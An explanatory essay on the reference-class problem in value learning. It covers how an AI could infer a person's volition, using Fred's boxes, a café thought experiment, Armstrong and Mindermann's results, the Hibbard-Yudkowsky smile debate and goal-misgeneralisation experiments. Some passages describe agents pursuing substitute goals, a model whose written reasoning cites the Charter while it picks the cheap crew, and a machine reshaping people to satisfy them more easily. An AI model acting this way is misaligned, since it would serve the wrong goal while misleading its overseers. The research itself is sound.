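# Choosing the reference class when an AI system infers human volitions

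## What is a volition, and why does inferring one need a reference class?

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system infers what people value from evidence such as what they do, what they say, or which of two outputs they prefer, instead of working from a fixed list of goals. *Value Learning*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. The entry describes a learner that considers many possible sets of values and weights each by how likely it is.

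Inferring what people value is appealing because nobody knows how to write it down as a list. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares the task to recognising cats. Programmers can hardly write a formal test for whether a video shows a cat, but they can train a recogniser on labelled examples, and perhaps values can be learned in the same indirect way. The comparison is weak because people nearly always agree on whether a picture shows a cat, but agree much less on which of a person's words and actions show what that person wants.

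### What Fred decides and what Fred wants

A person's volition is what they would want if their mistakes were corrected, which can differ from what they decide or ask for. The standard illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B. A friend who knows where the diamond is would not help Fred by giving him box A, even though he chose it.

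A mailing-list post from the year before, Yudkowsky's *Constructing volition* (2003), has a more exact version. Let U(x) be how much a person values an outcome x. Let P(x|a) be the probability that the person gives to x if they take action a, and F(x|a) the frequency with which x really follows a. To a first approximation, the decision and the volition are then the actions that come out highest on two different sums:

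$$\text{decision: } \arg\max_a \sum_x U(x)\,P(x\mid a) \qquad\qquad \text{volition: } \arg\max_a \sum_x U(x)\,F(x\mid a)$$

Suppose Fred values a diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, and is 70 per cent sure the diamond is in box A rather than box B. By his estimate, box A is worth 0.7 and box B is worth 0.3, so he takes A. If we replace his probabilities with the true frequencies, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The two calculations use the same values and differ only in the beliefs.

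This works if U and P are already known separately. Yudkowsky wrote his post in reply to an objection on that point from Wei Dai, another member of the list. Wei Dai had observed that for any pair U and P, infinitely many other pairs produce the same preferences among choices, so watching someone choose is not enough to separate what they value from what they believe. For example, suppose a second Fred wants an empty box and correctly believes that the diamond is in B. Both Freds ask for box A, but only the first is mistaken, so his volition is box B while the second Fred's is box A.

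Yudkowsky answered that an observer could go beyond people's choices and look inside the head to find out which parts of the mechanism produce liking and which produce expectation. He also gave an example of how people infer preferences without looking inside. Spinner wheel A is one-tenth red and wheel B is nine-tenths red. Someone says they would rather have a chocolate ice cream if A stops on red than a vanilla one if B does. If they read the wheels correctly, and going without ice cream counts as zero, chocolate must be worth more than nine times as much to them as vanilla. Or they might like vanilla better but believe, for some strange reason, that B almost never stops on red. Yudkowsky thought most people would guess that the speaker prefers chocolate.

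That guess is surely a good one, but it rests on how people in general read spinner wheels as well as on the speaker's choice. Whoever makes it has put the speaker into a class of people and used what is known about that class to fill in what the single choice left open. Examining the speaker's brain would still require comparison with other cases, because an investigator can identify a pattern as liking, rather than expecting or dreading, only after seeing it in cases where somebody plainly liked something. Inferring a volition means reasoning from other cases to this one, and somebody has to decide which other cases to use.

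### One patient, two frequencies

Statisticians and philosophers of probability have long known a similar problem, which the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach named. In a 1949 passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), he observed that we must place a single future event in a suitable class before we can find its probability, and that the same event fits into many classes with different probabilities.

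Suppose a woman of seventy-four asks to leave hospital tonight against her doctor's advice, and a nurse wants to know how likely the woman is to wish, a month from now, that she had stayed. The woman fits two groups that the hospital has surveyed by telephone (the figures are invented). Of 1,000 people who had left against advice, 400 (40 per cent) wished they had stayed. Of 500 people over seventy who had gone home early, for whatever reason, to a partner able to nurse them, 50 (10 per cent) wished they had stayed.

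Both figures are accurate, and the nurse can't find out which one applies by recounting the records. She could look only at people who belong to both groups, but there are just six of them, two with regrets, which is too few for a reliable percentage. If she keeps narrowing the class until everyone in it matches her patient in every respect, it will contain only the patient, who has no record yet. She has to balance having enough people in the class against matching the patient in the ways that matter. There are proposed rules for doing this, but she can't derive the rule from the counts.

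Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability each face their own variant of the problem, so giving up the frequency interpretation does not avoid it. According to Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, the root of the problem is that data do not determine the probability of an individual case.

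*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, by contrast, treats probabilities as the predictions of models and concludes that the reference-class problem is not really a problem. On that view, 40 per cent and 10 per cent are what two models predict, and there need not be a single true number for the nurse to find. This may well be right about probability, but it is not much help to the nurse, who must tell her one patient something. It would be no more help to an AI system that had to act on one answer.

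### Which desires, which people, which occasions

The question now changes from what the woman will feel in a month to what she wants. To serve her volition, a system needs some idea of what a volition is, and it will have learned that idea from cases in which particular people had particular desires on particular occasions. Those cases are its reference class, and each way of choosing them yields a candidate definition of volition. The choice has two dimensions.

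One choice is which of a person's own wants to count as their volition. The woman wants to sleep in her own bed tonight. She also wants to be well enough to go to her granddaughter's wedding in the spring, and she wishes hospitals did not frighten her so much. If the system's idea of volition comes only from cases like Fred's, where someone had a plain fact wrong, the system will depart from her request only if she also has a fact wrong, such as what her test results mean. If the idea also draws on cases where people acted out of fear and later regretted it, the system may depart from her request even though she understands her condition perfectly. Yudkowsky goes further in this direction with extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want under stated improvements such as knowing more or thinking for longer.

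Even the example of the two boxes leaves open exactly what a volition is. Yudkowsky lists four ways of explaining why giving Fred box A doesn't help him. Fred would be disappointed on opening it. He would look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and named A only as a guess. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. All four favour box B, but they refer to different things, namely a feeling, a later judgement, the object of a desire and a hypothetical choice. If Fred died before opening his box, he would never be disappointed or look back, but he would still have wanted the diamond.

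The reference class also depends on which people and occasions it includes. Facts about a population help less than one would expect in inferring what a particular person wants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) grants that there are regularities, such as high earners being more likely to prefer opera to country music, but argues that many choices arise in circumstances too personal for the population to offer a reliable precedent. A person's own past isn't a safe guide either. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) gives the example of leaving a party early, which is usually fine, but not when the party is your sister's bachelorette party. For the woman in hospital, the system might learn from what she has asked for at home or from what she asks for when she is in pain, and these could easily disagree.

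Even unlimited data about a person's behaviour would not settle which reference class to use. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses the attempt to learn, from human behaviour, a scoring of outcomes good enough for an AI system to do better by people than they could do for themselves. Shah allows the learner unlimited computing power and data, including the power to place a person in any simulated surroundings with false memories of the life that led there. A commenter replied that someone with different life experiences ends up as a different person with different values. The learner would then have the choices of countless versions of one person and would still need to know which versions to learn from. Another suggestion in the discussion was to start from the person as they are today and treat all their memories so far as part of them. This starting point is itself a choice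 of reference class, and Shah acknowledged that some people would find it somewhat arbitrary.

Most published research neither separates values from preferences nor specifies whose values an AI system should follow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 much-cited papers on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. It found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow. The figure for preferences is probably too high, because the sample was built from citations to four papers, three of them about training on human feedback. The sample also stops at 2024, and the annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether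 a paper defined value. Even so, these flaws are not enough to explain such high percentages. One paper in the sample was unusually frank in acknowledging that the language model GPT-3 had been aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the project's own labellers and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

### Why a volition is not a forecast

The hospital example has illustrated both problems so far, but it fails in one important respect: a forecast can be checked against what happens. In a month the woman will either regret leaving or not. Her answer alone proves little, but the hospital can find many patients for whom one method of grouping gives 40 per cent and the other gives 10, wait a month, and telephone them. The share who regret leaving must differ from at least one of the two predictions by at least 15 percentage points. Roth, Tolbert and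 Weinstein show that where two models differ substantially on many cases, those cases can always be used to improve at least one of the models, and that repeating this produces models that nearly agree on almost all cases. They do not claim that the process gives the correct probability for any individual, but with enough cases it does expose a bad choice of class.

A telephone call in a month's time can measure the woman's regret, but it can't settle whether her volition should be defined by that regret. One person may hold that her volition is what she would choose tonight if someone explained the facts to her clearly, and another that it is what she will endorse afterwards. They could accept every entry in the hospital's records, past and future, and still disagree about whether letting her go tonight respects her volition. The reference class helps to determine what the right answer about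 her volition is, whereas in forecasting it is a way to find an answer that exists without it.

Armstrong's *Learning values, or defining them?* illustrates the difference with two questions. One is whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand. The teapot question has a factual answer, though nobody has searched space well enough to be certain of it. Everything relevant about the match is already known, so the answer depends on how we define "won". Armstrong argues that many proposals for value learning are presented as ways to discover a person's true values, when they actually define those values as whatever a chosen procedure outputs. He thinks this does practical harm, because a researcher who believes in a hidden true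 answer will respond to a flaw in the procedure by trying to make it converge better instead of asking whether it is a good definition.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* takes values to be psychological facts, which would count against the football half of this argument. If values are psychological facts, the cases a system learns from are only evidence about them, much as the hospital's records are evidence about regret. This objection has some merit, because a large part of inferring a volition consists of teapot questions: where the diamond is, whether Fred would be disappointed, whether the woman has misunderstood her doctor. But the woman's fear tonight and her regret next month are both psychological facts, and calling values psychological facts does not settle which of them to count. Some of the volition therefore still has to be defined, though less than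 Armstrong's football match suggests.

The definition therefore has to be tested some other way. The person's own verdict is the obvious test, but it is less reliable than it looks. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, argues that signals from human beings are not an ideally reliable standard, because an AI system's actions can interfere with the signal and because people make mistakes, especially when the question is complicated. If a system persuaded the woman to be glad she had stayed, her favourable verdict would not support the definition.

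Hindsight can also make a definition of volition seem better than it is. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that people easily reconstruct an intention after the event, so almost any harm can pass as "unintended" unless someone fixes the intention independently of the outcome. Similarly, if we can wait to see what happens and then pick whichever of the woman's desires the outcome satisfied, every definition of volition passes. The two-box case avoids this problem because nearly everyone is sure that Fred wants box B before they have any theory of volition to defend. It is much less clear how much independent evidence of this kind exists for harder cases, and what it can correct.

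### Other names for the problem

AI researchers rarely call this a reference-class problem. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay treats it as the choice of an initial dynamic, his term for the first procedure for extrapolating volition, which may later rewrite itself. He accepts that the programmers must supply a satisfactory definition of volition before the system can look for a better one. Soares uses the term ambiguity identification for getting a system to detect what its training examples leave unclear and ask its operators about it. He worries that the system may fail to pick out which ambiguities are worth asking about. A system that has learned to value happy-looking people might spend a week asking about wind and another asking about differences in elevation, and its operators might lose interest long before it asks whether the people need to have brains.

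Goal misgeneralisation, as Großmann defines it, is a later failure in which a model behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. A system that learned what a volition is from the wrong cases could fail this way, but so could one whose designers knew exactly what they wanted and chose their training examples badly, so the term is broader than the present problem. The question of whose values to follow, which Smart and colleagues found was rarely answered, is too narrow because it concerns people and leaves out the desires within each person.

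Großmann also separates three difficulties in specifying what an AI system should be aligned with: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and coping with changes in that target, which occur partly because AI systems change what people value. Choosing a reference class for volition is mainly part of the first. But a value-learning system is built to deal with the second, so its designers may well mistake a disagreement about what wanting is for a lack of data about what people want.

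## Why can the same cases fit several definitions of volition?

Collecting more cases does not help a system choose between definitions of volition if every case fits all of them. In an invented example, a café wants an AI system to bring its customers what they want. The system considers three definitions of a customer's volition: what she picks, what she would pick if she were informed about the options, and what she endorses on reflection. Before training, it gives these definitions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three definitions make up its hypothesis space, meaning all the definitions to which it gives any probability. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how plausible each definition is.

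The trainers show the system a hundred orders and label each one with what the customer wanted. All hundred are easy. A woman asks for tea, knows that it is tea and doesn't regret it later, so every definition gives "tea" and the trainers write "tea". Suppose the system allows for slips by assuming that a label is right 95 per cent of the time. Under each definition, the probability of a hundred such labels is then 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.0059. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a definition by this figure and divides by the total for all three:

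$$P(\text{picks}\mid\text{100 cases})=\frac{0.5\times 0.0059}{(0.5+0.3+0.2)\times 0.0059}=0.5$$

The 0.0059 cancels, so the probability of this definition stays at 0.5, and the same calculation leaves the other two at 0.3 and 0.2. Another million cups of tea would not change these probabilities. A few labeling mistakes by the trainers would not change them either, because a wrong label is equally unlikely under all three definitions.

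The orders do give the system some information. If its hypotheses had also included the idea that people want whatever costs most, a few cheap orders would have nearly eliminated it. The gap is hard to notice because the system can predict the next cup of tea with high confidence and would pass any test made up of orders like those in its training.

A woman orders carrot cake. She doesn't know it is three days old, and she would order the lemon cake if she did. She is also trying to give up sugar, and when she thinks it over, she would rather have had no cake.

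| Candidate definition | Prior probability | Verdict on the tea order | Verdict on the carrot-cake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she picks | 0.5 | tea | carrot cake |
| What she would pick if informed | 0.3 | tea | lemon cake |
| What she endorses on reflection | 0.2 | tea | no cake |

The carrot-cake order is a distinguishing case, meaning that the candidate definitions imply different answers for it. A trustworthy label for it would shift the definitions' probabilities. Without one, a system that acts on its most probable definition brings her the stale carrot cake, because someone assigned that definition a probability of 0.5 in advance.

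### What behaviour leaves open

Watching what customers do, without labels, would not tell the system which definition to use. All three definitions are consistent with her ordering carrot cake, and differ only over whether the order was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this difficulty remains even if the system favors simpler explanations.

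They give the observer an unrealistic advantage. It already knows the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. They then treat the policy as the product of two hidden parts. Her reward function, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. If π is her policy, a planner and a reward function fit her behaviour when

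$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One example is the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any account of what she wants.

Some of the pairs of planner and reward function that fit the woman in the café are absurd, yet they all predict the same behavior for the rest of her life. With the planner just described, she may care about nothing at all. A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, fits her equally well if the reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. She is then perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does at every moment, even the stale cake. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a woman who hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option.

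A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to a program for any pair that fits gives a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a few short instructions, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

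The true pair is probably longer. It has to record, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. Her policy doesn't contain that information. Simplicity can't even distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite, because one short instruction reverses both halves of the true pair.

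Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture rather than prove that the true pair is complex, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0. They answer that in any reasonable language the short instructions stay short. They also consider counting a program's running time along with its length, but this doesn't remove the problem. Another option they consider is requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That requirement excludes the three pairs above but would probably admit others that divide the policy differently between planner and reward.

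A system that guesses wrong can do a great deal of damage. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted reward signals: for any policy π that the system follows,

$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

There is always some reward function, consistent with her behaviour, under which the system's regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

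The café's three definitions also differ in the planner they assume. If her volition is what she picks, her planner is free of mistakes. If it is what she would pick when informed, her planner allows for mistakes about facts such as the age of the cake. If it is what she endorses on reflection, her planner also allows for her giving in to temptation. Each planner turns a different reward function into the same order for carrot cake, so watching her order leaves the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The label could change them only because it adds a person's judgement about what she wanted.

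### Adding assumptions about error

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of them would let a system infer the rest from data.

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people usually choose the option they like better but sometimes make random mistakes. This rules out the interpretation that the woman hates everything she does. But real mistakes are often systematic. If she orders the stale cake every Tuesday because nobody tells her how old it is, a system that allows only for random mistakes will infer that she likes stale cake.

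A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggested a better assumption, in which a system could begin with how people want their lives to go while they are still working out their values. Shah replied that this assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do, except in what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most models of human error but could still be wrong. For instance, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might have been better off letting an AI system argue with them about what they care about. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. Shah added that a system using the wrong model might still get close enough for a great future, which is possible but a weak safeguard.

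Looking inside someone's head also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confident manner means he has the four tens. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each Alice. Anyone who reads the programs can tell which Alice wants what, provided that the variable called "probability of winning" really stands for that, but the parts of a brain don't come with names.

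Another suggestion is to treat apparent biases as efficient uses of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to do. They also object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which people certainly don't.

Behaviour can't show that an assumption about human error is wrong. More data will make a system more confident in the answer its assumption supports, whether or not the assumption is true. The modest assumptions are also too weak here. Assuming that people are mostly competent rules out the absurd pairs, but all three of the café's definitions still fit. To choose between them, the designers must decide whether giving in to a craving for cake is a mistake, which is a large part of what they wanted the system to find out.

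### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smile

Labelled examples bring in human judgement directly, and one of the earliest proposals for safe superintelligence relied on them. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that machines should instead have emotions that make them want people to be happy. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Hibbard himself warned that a machine maximising average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

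In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with such values would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiling faces. He supported this objection with a story, which may not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. As he retells it in *Magical Categories*, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another hundred photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second hundred photographs couldn't reveal this because they had the same flaw.

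Hibbard's first reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), complained that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He added that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a person. He had already changed his proposal in 2004 so that machines would keep relearning what human happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reward.

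In a reply also headed *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky separates telling two things apart from classifying them. Any computer can tell a smile from a molecular smiley, because the two images contain different pixels, but the pixels don't determine whether both belong under "happiness". If the training examples are three smiles and some dogs, cats, boats and a car, then "human smiles" and "human smiles and molecular smileys" fit them equally well. Even a network the size of a planet wouldn't remove this ambiguity. Yudkowsky also points out that someone who wanted a weather detector could have used the same photographs and labels as in the tank story, and been just as dismayed to get a tank detector.

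*Magical Categories* puts a number on the room for error. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images. Each way of sorting all those images into "smile" and "not smile" is a different concept, which gives

$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536}}$$

concepts, and any feasible set of labels leaves most of them open. Which one a learner adopts depends on how it generalises.

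In his last email in the exchange, again headed *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard replied that people agree on most classifications, and that this is how they understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if its training rewarded agreement with people. He accepted that some cases would be ambiguous, but didn't think a molecular smiley was one of them. He also thought it inconsistent to imagine a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to recognise a human being.

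Hibbard had used the same defence when another member of the mailing list suggested that the machine would just leave everyone's pleasure centres switched on. In an email of 8 June 2006, under the same heading, he answered that people wouldn't recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which they associate with love, meaningful work and good conversation, and that the machine would share their view.

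Yudkowsky is more convincing about what the examples contain. Hibbard's agreement signal adds information, but only as more examples, and *Magical Categories* applies the same objection to them, since the machine might mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers saying "yes". Hibbard was right, though, that a capable machine can learn how people classify things. A present-day language model could easily explain why a molecular smiley isn't a happy person. It is still an open question whether a system that has learned the human classification also acts on it, but experiments can test this.

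In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted that the machine would change people so that it could satisfy them more easily. He still rejected Yudkowsky's claim about smiling faces, and considered it moot now that he had found the real error. The mistake he admitted is arguably a better example of Yudkowsky's general point than the smiley. No training example would show a person whom a machine had altered to be easily pleased, so the examples couldn't determine whether that person's satisfaction counts. A case that could settle this doesn't exist until a machine is powerful enough to create one, and by then correcting its values may be difficult.

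### Training when two goals fit

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues deliberately trained agents on cases that fit two goals. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, but in training it was always at the right-hand end, so an agent would have scored the same by going for the coin or by just going right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

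This behaviour also had more than one possible explanation. The agent could have been going right or heading for the tall wall that the coin had always been next to, and the researchers needed further experiments to support the first explanation. In a maze game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). Its training had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the learning method.

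In another of their games, an agent learned to treat a means as an end. It earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. A system that learns from human choices could similarly conclude that people want money for its own sake, rather than for what it buys.

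A few distinguishing cases helped a lot in CoinRun. When 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents were far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find the coin anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese that served as the goal over a growing area around one corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Nobody could have told from the training levels how much variety each game would need.

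Later work tries to make better use of the rare cases that distinguish the true goal from a substitute. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to minimise an agent's worst regret. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on levels where the two goals conflict, so its regret there is high, and training to reduce that regret pushes the agent away from the wrong goal. The experiments also show why ordinary scores are poor evidence about goals. In two of the three games, every training method did well on levels where the two goals agreed, including the methods whose agents were pursuing the substitute. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that generalised correctly after it continued to learn in the new levels without reward information.

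Language models can generalise the same examples in different directions, depending on what they learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical chats about cheese, which included preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. A liking for either affordable things or American things could explain these preferences. Before the cheese chats, the researchers had trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. In the café, explaining to the system why customers want things might similarly change how it generalises from a hundred cups of tea.

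Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how firmly such explanations hold. Their models assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. A model can follow a Charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions cost, or follow Coin and hire the cheapest crews. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents describing one motive or the other, then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 assignments for which both motives led to the same choice of crew. On new voyages where the motives led to different choices, the Charter copy followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time, and the Coin copy followed Coin 92 per cent of the time.

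The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motive. The Charter copy now followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the Coin copy followed Coin 46 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect of the documents is brittle. A sensible learner should also respond in roughly this way, since the other 8,028 examples contain no information about which motive is right. In practice, it matters where such examples come from. In CoinRun, the researchers added the unusual levels on purpose, and those levels improved the agent's goal. But a careless labeller could just as easily supply 164 misleading examples, and disagreement between annotators could have a similar effect.

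Ordinary conversation would not have revealed the change. The versions of the Charter copy with and without the contrary examples showed similar knowledge of the Charter and endorsed it at similar rates. A related experiment on another model used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. That model's written reasoning often used ideas from the Charter, sometimes word for word, but the model still chose the cheap crew. This is a problem for Hibbard's defence, because a model can have the intended standard available and still act on a different one.

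Most conditions in this study had only one training run, and the main setting is simple and artificial. Still, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also found that documents had limited effects. The effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests.

Training cases can also be ambiguous by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces unintended behaviour in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is all public, to particular patterns in that data. The causes were often simple, such as an unnoticed correlation or a few narrow examples used to represent a broad concept. Volition examples drawn entirely from well-informed café customers would be too narrow in the same way.

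*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if training fits both the intended goal and a substantially different one, the resulting agent may pursue the different goal in new situations. The proof does not establish how likely this is. In the experiments, the outcome depended on the learning method, the earlier training and a handful of unusual examples.

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by fine-tuning models on mathematical examples that fit several rules and adding a plain-language description of the task to help select the intended rule. This is reasonable when the person writing the description knows the rule. For volition, however, someone who writes "people want what they would choose if informed" has already picked the definition.

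### Do these failures belong to the reference-class problem?

One philosophical argument is that failures like the CoinRun agent's are instances of the reference-class problem. It concerns mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that pursue objectives of their own. During training, such a model implicitly learns a reference class, the group of situations it treats as alike for the purposes of its objective. The objective works well enough inside this class but departs from what the designers intended outside it. On this account, the departure is structured and predictable because it depends on which features the model learned to rely on.

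The description fits the experiments well. The maze agent apparently put the yellow gem in the same class as the yellow line, and that grouping led to its mistake. The idea is also useful beyond mesa-optimisers, since a stray correlation in the data can lead a model to group cases badly whether or not it has an objective of its own.

Such failures are hard to predict without knowing which features the model relies on. Someone who knew that the maze agent relied on colour could have predicted its choice, but the researchers couldn't learn this from the training levels and found it out only by offering the agent the gem. Even after seeing the CoinRun agent fail, they needed more experiments to tell whether it had learned to go right or to go towards the wall. The argument is a reason to look for the features a model relies on before deploying it, but researchers can't use it to work out what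 those features are.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish the traditional reference-class problem of estimating a single individual's probability from one that can arise when machine learning is used to make predictions about many individuals. The training failures are closer to the second problem because a model applies a general rule to many cases, and researchers can expose a bad rule by testing it on the right kind of cases.

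The comparison explains how a system inferring volition might come to rely on the wrong cases, but not which cases are right. Langosco and colleagues knew from the start that the goal was the coin, so they could recognise the failure and add levels that corrected it. The café's trainers can label the carrot-cake order "lemon cake" only if they have already decided that her volition is what she would pick if she were informed.

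## Which kinds of desire should count as a person's volition?

The café's trainers could probably agree to label the stale-cake order "lemon cake", since hardly anyone wants to eat old cake by mistake. It is harder to say what someone wants when they have no facts wrong. Suppose Nora, a smoker, knows the risks as well as her doctor does. She smokes a cigarette every morning, and each time she wishes she did not want it. An AI system that does her shopping has to decide whether to count cigarettes as something she wants.

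The word "want" covers several things. A comment under *Outline of Possible Sources of Values*, a LessWrong post, lists eight utility functions (ways of scoring outcomes) that one person could have. One represents the person's choices, another follows from their moral principles, and another is what they would settle on after thinking for a long time. The last represents their "real values", and the commenter is unsure whether there is a fact about what those are.

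What Nora's volition is and what anyone may do about it are separate questions. Yudkowsky thinks a human helping another human should not go beyond what the other would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. An assistant could therefore buy Nora the cigarettes even after concluding that her volition is not to smoke. It would then be deferring to her rather than fulfilling her volition.

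### Six candidate definitions

On the simplest definition, Nora's volition is whatever she chooses. Economists call this a revealed preference, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the usual starting point for AI systems that learn from people. Choices are easy to observe, but this definition doesn't allow for any mistakes, so an AI system that used it would also give Fred the empty box.

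Correcting the choice for false beliefs fixes Fred's case. It would also help a smoker described in the conclusion of *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, who wrongly believes that smoking hardly affects health and would not smoke if they knew the truth. The paper leaves open whether an AI system should help this person smoke. Under the corrected-choice definition, it should not, but Nora would still get her cigarette because all her beliefs are true.

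Choices can also go wrong without any false belief. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one holding five treats and the other two, and then gets the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule, and few people would conclude from this that they wanted two.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that we look at what people want to want. Nora's desire for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and her wish not to have that desire is a second-order desire. Frankfurt says someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which is a narrower use of "volition" than Yudkowsky's. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university teaching page, he holds that every person has second-order volitions. He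 uses the word "wanton" for someone who has none and so doesn't care which desires they act on. One of his examples of someone who does have a second-order volition is an addict who takes a drug but wants to act on the desire not to take it. Nora is in much the same position, so on this definition her volition is not to smoke.

Perhaps Nora only dislikes the craving as people dislike an itch, in which case either a cigarette or a nicotine patch would relieve it. One test is whether she would mind losing a desire altogether. Most people would be happy never to itch again, but someone who wants children would object if a machine removed that wish instead of fulfilling it. Nora would gladly lose the craving but not her wish to stop, which suggests that the wish matters to her in a way the craving doesn't.

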